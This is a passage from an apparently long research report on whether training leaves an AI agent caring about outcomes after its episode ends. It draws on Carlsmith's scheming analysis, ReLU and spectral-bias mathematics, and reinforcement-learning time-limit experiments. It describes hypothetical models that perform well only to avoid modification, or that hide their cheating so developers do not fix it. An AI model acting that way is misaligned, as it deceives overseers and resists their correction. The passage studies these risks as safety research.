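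*Fitness-Seekers* describes a different pressure, which might work even on a model like that. A schemer has to work out that earning reward serves its long-term goal, and keep checking whether something else would serve the goal better. If this reasoning never changes the schemer's behaviour in training, Redwood Research suggests that the parts of the network that do it might atrophy. This pressure would not weaken as e shrinks, because it comes from the resources the reasoning uses and not from lost reward. However, a general pressure to use fewer resources could also favour beyond-episode goals, because a model whose goal is simply to get coins doesn't have to keep track of a deadline.

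How much of the concern survives depends on what Carlsmith calls slack, roughly how far a model can fall short of the maximum reward without training correcting it. In the f = 1 − x² example, any weight up to 0.02 would survive with slack of one part in ten thousand, and any weight up to 0.2 would survive with slack of one percent. Carefully designed temptations can expose a weight that training on ordinary episodes would leave in place, but Carlsmith is unsure whether developers will make these temptations varied and thorough enough to remove beyond-episode goals reliably.

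### Whether training could increase the weight

So far, training has either reduced the post-episode weight or left it alone. Some kinds of training could increase it.

The clearest case is the forecast-based reward described earlier. Suppose the supervisor's forecast adds s·g(x) to the reward. The agent then does best by weighting later outcomes exactly as the supervisor does, and its loss becomes (e − s)²·g′²/(2|f″|). Training pushes e toward s, whether e starts below or above it. *Two concepts of an episode*, a section of Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs*, accepts that it is natural to describe this as direct pressure toward a longer-term goal, though the goal still counts as beyond-episode.

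Developers might train a model on a supervisor's forecasts because they can't wait a year to see the results of each attempt. Carlsmith worries that forecasts shape long-term goals imprecisely. A supervisor might correctly judge that a plan will make a company successful in three years but fail to see that it will also do a lot of harm to other people. A reward based on the actual results could take that harm into account, but one based on the forecast may not. The model could therefore end up with a long-term goal other than the one its developers intended. It could also learn just to please the supervisor, in which case its goal might stay within the episode.

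Training might also lengthen a model's horizon because scheming would improve its score. Suppose a model learns to satisfy its curiosity within the episode, but its developers want it to help with their research. Its curiosity lowers its reward. Training could fix this by giving the model the goal its developers want or by making its curiosity long-term. In the second case, the model might do the research well for now to avoid modification and satisfy its curiosity later.

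Carlsmith points out that the second route is difficult because gradient descent makes small changes, each of which has to improve the reward, and a slightly longer horizon may not improve it at all. If the model comes to care about one extra hour, but its developers will go on modifying it for months, protecting its curiosity would bring it nothing within that hour, so it still has no reason to scheme. A longer horizon is at best useless until it reaches a time when the model is safe from modification. Carlsmith makes a similar point about a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. It seems unlikely that any tiny adjustment to his synapses would make him devoted to the far future.

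He doesn't rule the route out, because intuitions about what small steps can achieve are unreliable, as when people argued that eyes could not evolve. A network has so many parameters that a gradual path may exist that nobody would think of. Part of a model might also begin to scheme for unrelated reasons, and gradient descent could then gradually strengthen that part because doing so raises the score.

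If episodes last a month, training responds to outcomes up to a month after an action, so the model has a reason to care about the whole month but still none to care about the distant future. Carlsmith observes that no training process on Earth could penalize a model for ignoring the state of distant galaxies in the year five trillion. He nevertheless suspects that long episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, because the model gets more practice at thinking about remote consequences and its goals might more easily attach to them. He also has a vaguer sense that the model would be more inclined to drop the limit altogether, but admits that he can't justify this. It isn't clear to him that five minutes is a simpler limit for a network to learn than a month.

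Concern for later outcomes might also increase merely because it accompanies success. In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with an answer supposedly suggested by another person. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the model followed nearly every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Deferring to suggestions had coincided with correct answers often enough for training to strengthen it.

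Similarly, if an agent's most farsighted episodes also tended to be its most successful, training might make it more farsighted, including about what happens after the episode ends. But the experiment did not involve time horizons. Deference helped the model whenever the suggestion was right, whereas concern for what happens after the boundary doesn't help the agent earn reward, so training would reinforce it only if it came with planning skills that do.

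### Isolated and interacting episodes

In a March 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research and a co-author applied some of these considerations to reward-seeking models. Such a model might seek only the reward that reinforces its current action, or it might seek reward for every running copy of itself. They thought the first kind somewhat more likely, at 55%.

According to the analysis, a model could learn the wider goal first. Training text tends to refer to an AI system by a single name, as though all its copies were one individual, and developers often also train the model to have a consistent character. When the model later begins to pursue reward, it may therefore treat "its" reward as including the reward other copies receive. The post-episode weight would then start high, and training would have to reduce it.

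Whether training penalizes concern beyond the episode depends on whether episodes interact. If they are isolated (g′ is zero), the model can't help its other copies, so its wider concern doesn't lower its reward. Mallen and his co-author think the pressure may then be weak or absent, and that such models could survive training without hiding anything. That possibility accounts for the 20% they gave to models that want reward beyond the episode and don't hide it.

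Training can penalize concern for other episodes when episodes interact. For example, one safety method rewards a model in a separate episode for honestly explaining what it did in an earlier one. If the model cheated on a task and cares only about the current episode, it will confess to get the reward. If it also cares about later episodes, it may keep quiet so that the developers don't fix the flaw it exploited, and so get a lower score. A similar conflict could arise when several copies work on the same software and each earns reward for its own part. A copy that neglects its part to help another would lose reward.

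The analysis expects some interaction of this kind in the near future, which is one reason it favours models that care only about the current episode. It also expects that near-future models won't be very good at hiding their goals, and that their sense of what counts as "self" will be easy to change. That changeable sense of self supports Dai's assumption that something like an adjustable weight exists. Seeking reward for one episode and seeking it for many share most of their machinery, so a small update might turn either into the other. The analysis notes that a slight shift toward the wider goal meets little resistance because it hardly alters what the model does, as the derivation also predicts for small weights. This could also let goals drift during deployment.

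The percentages apply only to models that pursue reward. In the discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, people disagree about whether the everyday behaviour of current models looks like reward-seeking. The estimates are also more about whose reward the model wants than about how its concern changes over time. A model that wanted reward for all its copies might care about next year's copies as much as today's, or hardly at all.

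When they wrote, Mallen and his co-author believed that training on tasks with automatically checkable answers did not involve several agents. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research presumes that developers do use multi-agent training for newer models. Whether such training reduces concern for other copies depends on how developers assign the reward. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which can include the work of several copies. If each copy earns reward only for its own part, training discourages it from sacrificing that part to help the others. If they all share one reward for the finished project, they are in the same episode, and training encourages each of them to help.

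## Whether neural networks can learn a sharp jump

Hubinger's argument depends partly on whether a network learns a gradual decline more easily than a sudden drop. Researchers have studied sharp drops for other purposes, such as classifying images and simulating physics, and many of their results apply to any function a network computes. None of them trained a network on a weight function like w(t), so the applications to the coin agent below are original to this report.

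### Building a drop from two units

Many of the networks in these studies consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if that input is positive, and zero otherwise. This function is continuous, so a network of ReLUs also computes a continuous function. It can't produce a true jump, but it can produce a very steep slope.

Petersen and Voigtlaender (2017), in *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks*, give a simple recipe for one. Two ReLUs receive the same input x, the second starts to rise a distance a after the first, and the network subtracts the second from the first:

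step(x) = ReLU(x/a) − ReLU(x/a − 1)

When the input is below 0, both units are off and the output is 0. Between 0 and a, only the first unit is on, so the output climbs from 0 to 1. Beyond a, both units rise at the same rate, so their difference stays at 1. The network needs five nonzero weights, each equal to 1/a, 1 or −1, and its output matches a true jump exactly outside the ramp from 0 to a.

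For the coin agent's cutoff, we turn the step upside down and move it to the bell at minute ten, which takes two more nonzero weights:

w(t) = 1 − ReLU((t − 10)/a) + ReLU((t − 10)/a − 1)

With a = 0.1 minutes, or six seconds, it gives these values:

| Minute | First unit | Second unit | Weight on a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10.03 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 10.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
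| 1,000 | 9,900 | 9,899 | 0 |

A tiny network can therefore represent a goal that ignores everything that happens six or more seconds after the bell. A narrower ramp needs larger weights but no extra units.

The zeros in the last two rows depend on two slopes cancelling exactly. If training left the second unit's output weight at 0.999 instead of 1, w would keep falling by 0.01 per minute after the bell and would reach about −1 after 100 minutes. An agent with that goal would give up coins now to prevent anyone from collecting coins then. With an output weight of 1.001, its concern would grow without limit. Units that level off, such as the S-shaped tanh function, don't drift like this. A ReLU network can represent a hard cutoff, but keeping w at zero at all later times requires precise parameters, and something in training would have to favor that precision.

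### What sharpness costs

A wide enough network can approximate almost any curve, so the practical limit may be the size of its weights. Developers often penalize large weights, and training can also keep them small without a penalty. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, worked out how large the weights have to be. They considered ReLU networks with one input and one hidden layer of unlimited width, and took half the sum of the squared weights (leaving out the biases, the constants that shift each unit) as the cost. The lowest cost at which such a network can represent a function f is

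max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| )

The integral adds up every change of slope along the curve. A cutoff is level at both ends, so the second term is zero. A ramp that falls from 1 to 0 over a width a has slope 0, then −1/a, then 0 again. Its slope changes by 1/a twice, so the integral, and therefore the minimum, is 2/a. Halving the width doubles it. The two-unit recipe achieves this minimum if we rescale each unit so that its incoming and outgoing weights are the same size.

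Here are the costs of several possible goals for the coin agent, with time in minutes and full weight before minute 0:

| Goal | Cost |
|---|---|
| No time limit | 0 |
| Straight decline to zero from minute 0 to minute 10 | 0.2 |
| Halving every five minutes from minute 0 | 0.28 |
| Drop to zero over one minute at the bell | 2 |
| Drop to zero over six seconds at the bell | 20 |
| Drop to 0.01 over six seconds at the bell | 19.8 |

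Gradual decay requires much smaller weights than a sharp cutoff, which supports the argument that concern leaks past the cutoff. But a goal with no time limit requires even smaller weights, so if weight size alone determined what the network learned, the agent's concern wouldn't decay at all. And letting concern drop to 0.01 instead of zero reduces the required weight size by only 1%, so the large weights needed for a sharp drop give little reason to expect a small, constant level of concern after the cutoff.

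The penalty for the six-second drop also depends on the network's unit of time. It is 20 if time is in minutes, a third if it is in seconds, and 200 if it is a fraction of the ten-minute episode.

To see how far this cost would widen the edge, suppose that training fits w(t) to a true jump, using data from both sides of the bell. It minimizes the squared error, added up over time, plus λ times the cost. A ramp of width a centred on the bell has a total squared error of a/12, so training minimizes

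a/12 + 2λ/a

The best width for the ramp is √(24λ). With λ = 0.00001, the value that Savarese and colleagues used in a demonstration, the ramp is just under one second wide. A penalty a thousand times stronger widens it to about half a minute. Neither penalty adds any weight beyond the end of the ramp.

### Sharp detail takes longer to learn

A network that can represent a sharp drop may still be slow to learn one. We can write a curve as a sum of waves, where slow waves give the broad shape and fast waves the fine detail. A sharp drop needs waves of every frequency, but gradient-trained networks tend to learn the slow ones first, a tendency researchers call spectral bias. A network that has learned only the slow waves will produce a slope with ripples on either side of it.

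Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) gave one of the first demonstrations in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. They trained a six-layer ReLU network on a sum of ten waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest. Its weights grew as it fitted the faster waves, as the cost formula would suggest. When they made small random changes to the trained weights, the network's fit to the fast waves worsened most.

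Later experiments have found the same order of learning with many kinds of network, loss function and optimizer, according to a review by Xu, Zhang and Cai (2025), *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods*. The review gives a simple explanation for a network with one layer of tanh units. If a unit's input weight is w, an error at frequency k contributes to the update roughly in proportion to e^(−πk/2w). An error at frequency 1 therefore contributes about 540 times as much as an equal error at frequency 5 when w = 1, and about 290,000 times as much when w = 0.5. Weights are usually small, so slow waves dominate the updates. Developers can weaken this bias by also penalizing errors in the curve's slope, which gives fast waves more influence.

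The extra training needed to learn sharp detail depends on the network. In the simple model of *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026), n training steps are enough to learn frequencies up to about (εn)^(1/4), where ε is a constant, so detail twice as fine takes 16 times as many steps. Li and Pathak (2021), in *Functional Regularization for Reinforcement Learning via Learned Fourier Features*, use an estimate for ordinary ReLU networks that implies only four times as many. Much of this theory treats a very wide network as nearly linear in its parameters, which *Spectral methods* (2026) accepts as an explanation only in certain situations. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) adds that the bends in ReLUs weaken the bias toward low frequencies. However, it also notes that high-frequency errors often remain after the overall loss has stopped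 falling, so a flat training curve doesn't prove that a network has learned a sharp edge.

In reinforcement learning, the bias can affect value networks, which estimate future reward. Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022), in *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, built a toy world in which the agent's position is a number between 0 and 1 that also serves as its reward. The agent has two actions, each of which moves it according to a random zigzag function. The correct values are jagged because neighbouring positions can lead to quite different futures.

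A four-layer network trained for 400 passes through the data smoothed out much of this detail. To test whether the reinforcement learning algorithm was the cause, the researchers trained the same network directly on the correct values, and it still underfitted them. A network three times as deep did no better, but the original network fitted the values well when trained for 2,000 passes.

Their remedy was to convert the input into a set of waves, called Fourier features, before passing it to the rest of the network. Because the set included fast waves, the network fitted the jagged values in 400 passes. In simulated robot tasks, networks with Fourier features matched the performance of ordinary ones with a quarter of the updates for a walking robot and a sixth for a running four-legged robot. This blurring seems to come mostly from limited training, and developers can reduce it.

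Li and Pathak, by contrast, argued that ordinary value networks learn too much high-frequency detail, including noise in their own training targets, and they tuned their Fourier features to smooth it out. Researchers disagree about whether these networks are too smooth or too jagged, so it is hard to maintain that they cannot learn a sharp edge.

A value network's estimates also differ from the agent's goal. The coin agent might misjudge how many coins it can still collect in the last few seconds, especially if it doesn't receive the remaining time as an input. It could make this mistake about future reward without caring about coins after the bell.

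### A blurred edge is not a long tail

If spectral bias does apply to a learned weight function, the function should have a *blurred edge*, a drop spread over a short interval around the boundary that narrows as training continues. But the argument for leaking concern requires a *long tail*, which is weight on outcomes far beyond the boundary.

A ramp one minute wide and centred on the bell reaches zero half a minute after it, so the total weight after the bell equals 7.5 seconds of full concern. If the weight instead halves every five minutes from the start of the episode, it is still 0.25 at the bell, and the weight after the bell totals about 1.8 minutes of full concern. With a floor of 0.01, the total passes the ramp's after 12.5 minutes and keeps growing. How much any of these tails matters depends on what the agent could gain after the bell.

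If training supplied the correct weights for times before and after the cutoff, spectral bias would help to remove a long tail of concern. A weight that stays at 0.01 for hours after the cutoff is a broad, slowly varying error, and gradient training tends to correct such errors before those right at the cutoff.

An agent's behaviour can also change more sharply than the function behind it. Petersen and Voigtlaender note that a classifier whose probabilities vary smoothly will still change its answers abruptly if it always gives the most likely label. Similarly, the coin agent could have smooth weights but switch abruptly to another option when that option becomes slightly more valuable.

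### Cutoffs without a steep slope

The results above are about networks that compute a steep function of a continuous input, which a learned goal may not need. For an agent that acts in discrete steps, a ramp no wider than one step works as a cutoff, and making it steeper would change nothing. If the coin agent acts once a second, the ramp can fall between step 600 and step 601. Its cost is only 2 if the network counts in steps.

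Language models have learned thresholds on discrete quantities from ordinary text. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) tested a small language model on sentences about an event that began in a year such as 1732 and ended in 17-something, and measured the probability the model gave each possible ending. On average, years after the start received 81.7 percentage points more probability than the other years. The model had learned the rule imperfectly, since up to 9% of the probability could still have been on impossible years. The probability rose by only 6 points from the year just before the start to the year just after it, though the model also had to divide its probability among many plausible end years. The experiment measured predictions about text, so it supports the claim that a model can learn such a threshold but doesn't show whether the model's concern would have one.

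The boundary may also be marked by a symbol in the agent's input. If this marker is 0 before the bell and 1 after it, the network can compute w = 1 − marker, which needs no steep slope. But the cutoff then depends on the marker, so if the agent later works somewhere with no bell, the marker stays at 0 and the agent cares about coins for as long as it runs.

Some goals, such as that of Carlsmith's honest model, don't involve a function of time, so evidence about steep slopes doesn't apply to them.

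### The tail is an extrapolation

The calculation of the ramp's width assumed training data from both sides of the bell. Real episodes provide no data from after the bell, so apart from any pressure against giving up reward, the network's weight on a coin at minute 11 is extrapolated from earlier times.

Savarese and colleagues proved that joining a finite set of points with straight lines always keeps a network's weights as small as fitting those points allows. If every coin before the bell has weight 1, the only curve that does this is a flat line that stays at 1 forever. This matches Carlsmith's prediction that goals don't have time limits by default, but it comes from the mathematics of small network weights.

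If the weights decline during the episode, the theory doesn't settle what happens next. Suppose they are 1, 0.5 and 0.25 at minutes 0, 5 and 10. The lowest possible cost is then 0.1, and all of these continuations achieve it:

- The weight stays at 0.25 forever.
- It goes on halving every five minutes, as in Hubinger's argument.
- It falls in a straight line, reaches zero at minute 15 and then becomes negative.

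The continued discount curve therefore requires the same weight norm as a permanent floor or a line that ends in aversion to later coins. Such ties also occur in practice. When Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 units on the same ten points, both reached the minimum norm but learned different curves.

The network's design also affects the tail. Yang and colleagues show that in ordinary ReLU and tanh networks, an update for one input also changes the output for quite different inputs. Learning that coins matter at minute 9 would then tend to make them matter at minute 11. Fourier features can make updates much more local. Li and Pathak derive a formula for very wide two-layer networks with inputs on a circle, in which σ controls how rapidly these features oscillate. Under this formula, two inputs one radius apart have about 75% of the maximum similarity when σ = 0.1,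 and almost none when σ = 10.

With highly local updates, training on data from before the bell would hardly change the network's output well after it. In the idealized wide network, that output starts at zero and would stay near it, so the agent would end up with something close to a cutoff even though it never saw data from after the bell. A real network starts with small random outputs and may have learned a great deal before it is trained on the coins, so its output well after the bell could be almost anything.

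### A cutoff on the wrong clock

A sharp cutoff can still fall long after the episode boundary, because a model's limit may not be defined in calendar time. Carlsmith suggests units such as simulated steps, tokens, clicks or passes through the network. These don't correspond to a fixed number of seconds, since developers can pause training or change the speed of a simulation, and a user may wait a day before replying.

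Suppose the coin agent learns to care about 600 steps. In training, each step is one simulated second and the simulator runs at 50 times normal speed, so 600 steps take 12 real seconds. In a real yard, at one step per second, they take ten minutes. If a person has to approve each step and takes an hour each time, the 600 steps take 25 days. The agent's goal hasn't changed, but it now has reason to plan for outcomes several weeks away.

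Carlsmith thinks such mismatches favour beyond-episode goals because a goal stays within the episode only if it stays within a limit measured in calendar time. He also suspects that a model may have no clear sense of time while its goals are forming, and worries that his own emphasis on episodes makes them seem a more natural unit for a model's motives than they are. The argument about calendar time is convincing when an agent works more slowly than it did in training. But a limit of 600 steps still limits the agent's concern, and an agent that works faster than it did in training will reach that limit sooner. The mismatch makes it hard to predict when the agent's concern will stop, which is a different problem from concern that fades but never ends.

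*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence about the units that language models track. It studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model adds up token lengths to keep a running count of characters, and estimates how far it is from the end of the line. It learned to do this although its direct input is a series of tokens, not the layout of a page.

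Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar counters in three smaller models. They found tidy ones for quantities that a model can work out from the current token, but not for those that it has to infer from meaning or work out by combining information across positions. Claude's character count is an exception, since it combines information from many tokens. Still, a model usually has to infer elapsed calendar time, so a limit in tokens or characters is probably easier to learn than one in hours.

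### Episodes longer than those in training

A cutoff learned on short episodes may also weaken in longer ones. Most language models gather information from earlier text through attention. An attention head gives each token a score s, and the softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of token i = e^(s_i/θ) / Σ_j e^(s_j/θ)

The temperature θ controls how strongly the head favours high scores. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) proves that if all scores lie within a range of width δ, no token among n can have a share above e^(δ/θ)/n, so every share must eventually shrink toward zero as the text grows. The paper also proves that scores in a standard language model do stay within a fixed range, because the model has a finite vocabulary and its layers compute continuous functions. A wider range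 requires larger weights, much as a steeper ramp does.

In one test, a small network was trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. It was right 98.6% of the time at that size, but its accuracy fell to 81.3% with 256 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Lowering the temperature when attention was too spread out helped only a little, raising accuracy to 57.7% with 1,024 items and 14.0% with 16,384.

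Suppose the coin agent is a language model, and one of its heads detects the end of the episode by attending to a token that marks the bell. Let θ = 1 and δ = 5.7, about the average that Veličković and colleagues measured in Gemma 2B, a small model from Google. In the most favourable case, the bell has the top score and every other token the lowest, so the bell's share is e^5.7/(e^5.7 + n − 1). If the agent's weight on new coins is 1 minus that share, it changes as follows:

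| Tokens in the text | Bell's share of attention | Weight on new coins |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 600 | 33% | 0.67 |
| 16,384 | 2% | 0.98 |

The agent's concern almost disappears at the end of the episode, then returns as more text accumulates. This is worse than a blurred cutoff, which only affects concern for outcomes near the boundary. Of the limits on sharpness discussed here, this one could most directly lead the agent to care about outcomes long after the episode ends.

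It isn't inevitable at realistic lengths, though. The widest range that Veličković and colleagues found in Gemma 2B was 14.8, and a head with that range could still give the bell over 99% of its attention among 16,384 tokens. Later layers might also respond strongly to a small share of attention. The proof doesn't cover networks that attend only to nearby tokens or that contain true discontinuities, but such designs have had less success at large scale. Dilution could even reduce the agent's concern, if that concern depends on attending to an early instruction to collect coins. Developers could find out which happens by ringing the bell early in a long transcript and then offering the agent the same trade at increasing distances from it.

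## What reinforcement learning agents learn about deadlines

Researchers often train agents in episodes with fixed time limits, and a few have examined what the agents learn about those limits. These agents learned from reward, so the experiments come closer to the coin agent than studies of curve fitting do, although none was designed to measure concern for later outcomes. The fullest study, *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018), compares time-aware agents, which receive the remaining time as an input, with agents that don't receive it.

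### Acting on the last step

Their simplest task, the Last Moment problem, has two states. The agent starts in state A, where on each step it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and every further step there brings a penalty of 1. In a ten-step episode, an agent that jumps on the first step gains 1 and then loses 9, while one that jumps on the tenth step keeps its 1 because the episode ends before the penalties begin.

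A time-aware agent can learn to wait for nine steps and then jump. To an agent without a clock, A looks the same on the tenth step as on the first, so the best it can do is stay there. (In a two-step episode, it could earn 0.25 on average by jumping with probability one half.)

The Queue of Cars requires finer judgement. The agent sits in slow traffic nine slots from an exit and earns a reward of 1 only if it reaches the exit in time. Staying in line has a 50% chance of moving it forward one slot. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it forward, but also a 10% chance of a crash that ends the episode.

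Suppose the agent is one slot from the exit. With one step left, it should overtake, because that gives it an 80% chance of reaching the exit, compared with 50% if it stays in line. With two steps left, staying in line and overtaking only if that fails (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90%) is slightly better than overtaking at once (0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 88%).

Pardo and colleagues trained agents on this task with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm. The time-aware agent learned to adapt its risk-taking to its position and the time left. Agents that could not observe the time left could learn only a fixed mix of choices for each position, and the mixes they learned were poor and varied between training runs.

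The researchers also ran PPO on 19 simulated control tasks, nearly all with a limit of 1,000 steps. Adding the remaining time to the input made training more stable and raised scores significantly on several tasks. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, agents without this input often performed as well at first, then stopped improving once they were good enough to reach the time limit regularly. With γ = 1, their training often broke down, because the same posture could be followed by hundreds of further rewards or almost none, depending on the time left.

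In a pole-balancing task, the time-aware agent's estimate of its future reward fell accurately as the time limit approached, while the agent without a clock slowly learned one average value for the whole episode. If each step earns 1 and γ is 1, the correct estimate is the number of steps left, which falls in a straight line to zero.

Reward stops abruptly at the time limit, but the network estimates the total reward still to come, which shrinks gradually as the limit approaches. The network never had to fit a jump, so we can't infer from its accuracy whether it could learn a weight function with a sharp edge.

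The agents' behaviour could still change sharply. In another task, a one-legged robot earns reward for hopping forward. In 300-step episodes, the time-aware agent learned to throw itself forward just before the limit to gain a little distance as it fell. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish" and note that the fall would end the run if the simulation continued. The agent without a clock didn't learn to dive, and with γ = 1 it learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright.

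### Value from goals out of reach

An agent that can't tell how much time is left can also act as though rewards past the time limit counted. Pardo and colleagues showed this in a grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20 points. Each episode started in a random cell and lasted at most three steps. The agent lost 1 point for each move and nothing for staying put, so it should have stayed where it was when both goals were too far away to reach in time.

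The agents used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each situation. After a step with reward r, the algorithm moves its estimate towards

r + γ · (value of the best action in the next cell)

or towards r alone if the episode has ended. Updating one estimate from another in this way is called bootstrapping. The time-aware agent kept a separate table of estimates for each time step and easily learned the best policy. The other agent used one table throughout.

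For the agent with one table, a third of its moves fell on the last step of an episode, so it drew on the next cell's value only two-thirds of the time. For cells that don't touch a goal, the estimates settle at

v = −1 + (2/3) · γ · (value of the best neighbouring cell)

With γ = 0.99, and leaving the smaller goal aside, this formula gives the following values at the start of an episode:

| Moves needed to reach the large goal | Value learned without a clock | Correct value with three steps left |
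|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 0 |

The correct value of a cell four moves from the goal is zero, but the agent learns a higher value because its estimate draws on cells nearer the goal. It therefore heads for the goal, incurs a penalty of 3 over three moves, and runs out of time.

Policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE avoid this leak if they use complete returns, the total reward that the agent actually received. From that cell, walking towards the goal returns −3 and staying returns 0, so the agent learns to stay. Complete returns are enough here because the best policy doesn't need to track time, since an agent close enough to a goal can set off at once. In the Last Moment problem, the agent has to know which step it is on, so complete returns aren't enough.

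An observer could easily mistake this value leakage for post-episode weight, because the agent loses reward within the episode by approaching a goal that it could reach only afterwards. More training doesn't correct this behavior, since Pardo and colleagues trained the agents until their estimates converged. So Dai's argument that training removes any concern that reduces in-episode reward doesn't hold for every algorithm. But the cause here is a mistaken estimate, and giving the agent a clock would correct it, so anyone testing for post-episode weight should do that first.

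An agent can sometimes tell the time without being given a clock. Pardo and colleagues point out that a robot moving forward can infer the time from the distance it has covered, and that networks with memory can keep some track of it. They offer this as one reason agents without a clock often do fairly well. They also note that some time limits are too long for agents to reach often, and that heavy discounting reduces the confusion caused by not knowing the time.

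### Counting reward past the time limit

Engineers often want an agent to carry on indefinitely, and impose a time limit only to make its experience more varied. Pardo and colleagues recommend *partial-episode bootstrapping* for such tasks. If the agent falls over, the episode has really ended, so the update uses only the reward, r. If time runs out, the update uses r + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the estimated value of carrying on from the last state, s′. The agent can learn that estimate from other episodes in which it reached a similar state with time to spare.

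With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, an endless run has a discounted return of 100. If episodes are limited to 200 steps, rewards from after the limit would make up about 13 of that 100 at the start of an episode and 99 at the last step.

Pardo and colleagues trained the hopping robot this way on episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, about two hours. In the grid, the agent learned to head for the larger goal wherever it started. In a third task, the agent pushed a cube to one target after another. Its training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually long enough to reach one target, but in 1,000-step tests it reached far more targets than an agent trained without bootstrapping at the limit.

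The robot's training target included the estimated value of what would come after the 200-step cutoff, so its million steps of hopping are not evidence that concern spreads past the boundary set by training. Like the supervisor's forecast described earlier, this estimate brings an expected later outcome into the present update. The engineers called 200 steps an episode, but training penalized the agent for ignoring what would have come next.

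*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this practice as standard for off-policy methods, which learn from stored experience. *rl-triton* (2026), a reinforcement learning library, also sets the next state's value to zero when an episode ends naturally and estimates that value when the episode is cut off. A developer who wants to know how far ahead training rewarded an agent to look has to check which of these two methods the code used for cutoffs.

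### Giving up reward for a successor

Partial-episode bootstrapping extends the target deliberately. The unintended cooperation that Krueger and colleagues found arose in a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set γ to 0, so that each update counted only the current reward, and the agent couldn't observe its previous action. Each step was effectively its own episode, and the researchers wanted the agent to defect.

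Agents trained with REINFORCE alone almost always learned to defect. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer algorithm that ran over 10, 100 or 1,000 agents, each still learning with REINFORCE. After every T steps, it replaced the lowest-scoring 20% of agents with copies of agents from the top 20%, ranked by latest reward. Large populations often came to cooperate more than they defected, and shorter intervals between selections made this more likely.

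Selection over several steps favours agents whose past cooperation has raised their current reward. But some populations cooperated even when selection happened after every step. To explain this, Krueger and colleagues imagine five cooperators, each scoring 0. One switches to defection and scores 0.5, so the algorithm copies it. One step later, its defection has lowered its score to −0.5, below the remaining cooperators, and the algorithm replaces it. Defection raises an agent's score for only one step, so it has trouble spreading.

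In a separate test, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer REINFORCE algorithm that maximized total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1, as expected if counting later reward caused it.

A Q-learning agent could learn to cooperate without any outer algorithm. It tracked the average reward that followed each action and usually chose the action with the higher average, but 10% of the time it chose at random. In 10 of 30 runs it learned to cooperate most of the time, at rates of around 80–90% in the runs that the paper describes in detail. Cooperation persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

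However, this required the agent to start with one artificial memory of losing 0.5 by defecting and to act as though it had just cooperated. Without this kind of start, it always learned to defect.

The payoffs may explain how cooperation can last. An agent that switches from cooperation to defection gains 0.5 once, then loses 0.5 on each step that it continues to defect. Those losses lower the average for defection until it falls below the average for cooperation, and the agent switches back. In the cooperative runs, both averages stayed near −0.07.

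In the other runs, the averages were about −0.45 for defection and −0.92 for cooperation. Those agents cooperated only in occasional random moves, nearly always just after defecting, when cooperation scores −1. The algorithm attributes the effects of the previous action to the current one, because the two actions are usually the same.

Krueger and colleagues found a partial remedy, which they call context swapping. They rotated the agents through separate copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one agent's cooperation went to another. This reduced cooperation to nearly the baseline rate in most settings, although it still reached 20% in some runs with ten agents and selection after every step. No Q-learning run with context swapping ended in mostly cooperative behaviour.

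The remedy failed in a simulated news service, where recommendations changed what readers liked. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions more accurate but also made readers' interests change faster and further.

Carlsmith gives a similar example, in which developers train 1,000 agents on 100 games each and keep whichever does best in the last game. If agents could sacrifice earlier games to do better in the last one, this selection would favour those that did. He adds that such selection may be much weaker than the pressure from gradient descent, depending on the details. Anyone who wants agents to ignore later episodes still has to examine both the update rule and how developers choose between models.

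### Language agents trained across attempts

Some developers now reward sacrifices across episodes on purpose. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained a small language model on sequences of up to three attempts at the same task. After a failure, the model wrote a reflection and tried again. Its actions earned credit for reward in later attempts, with a weight of 0.6 for the next attempt and 0.36 for the one after. They compared it with models trained on separate attempts, and the best of those gave these success rates:

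| Task | Separate attempts: first try | Separate attempts: within three tries | Linked attempts: first try | Linked attempts: within three tries |
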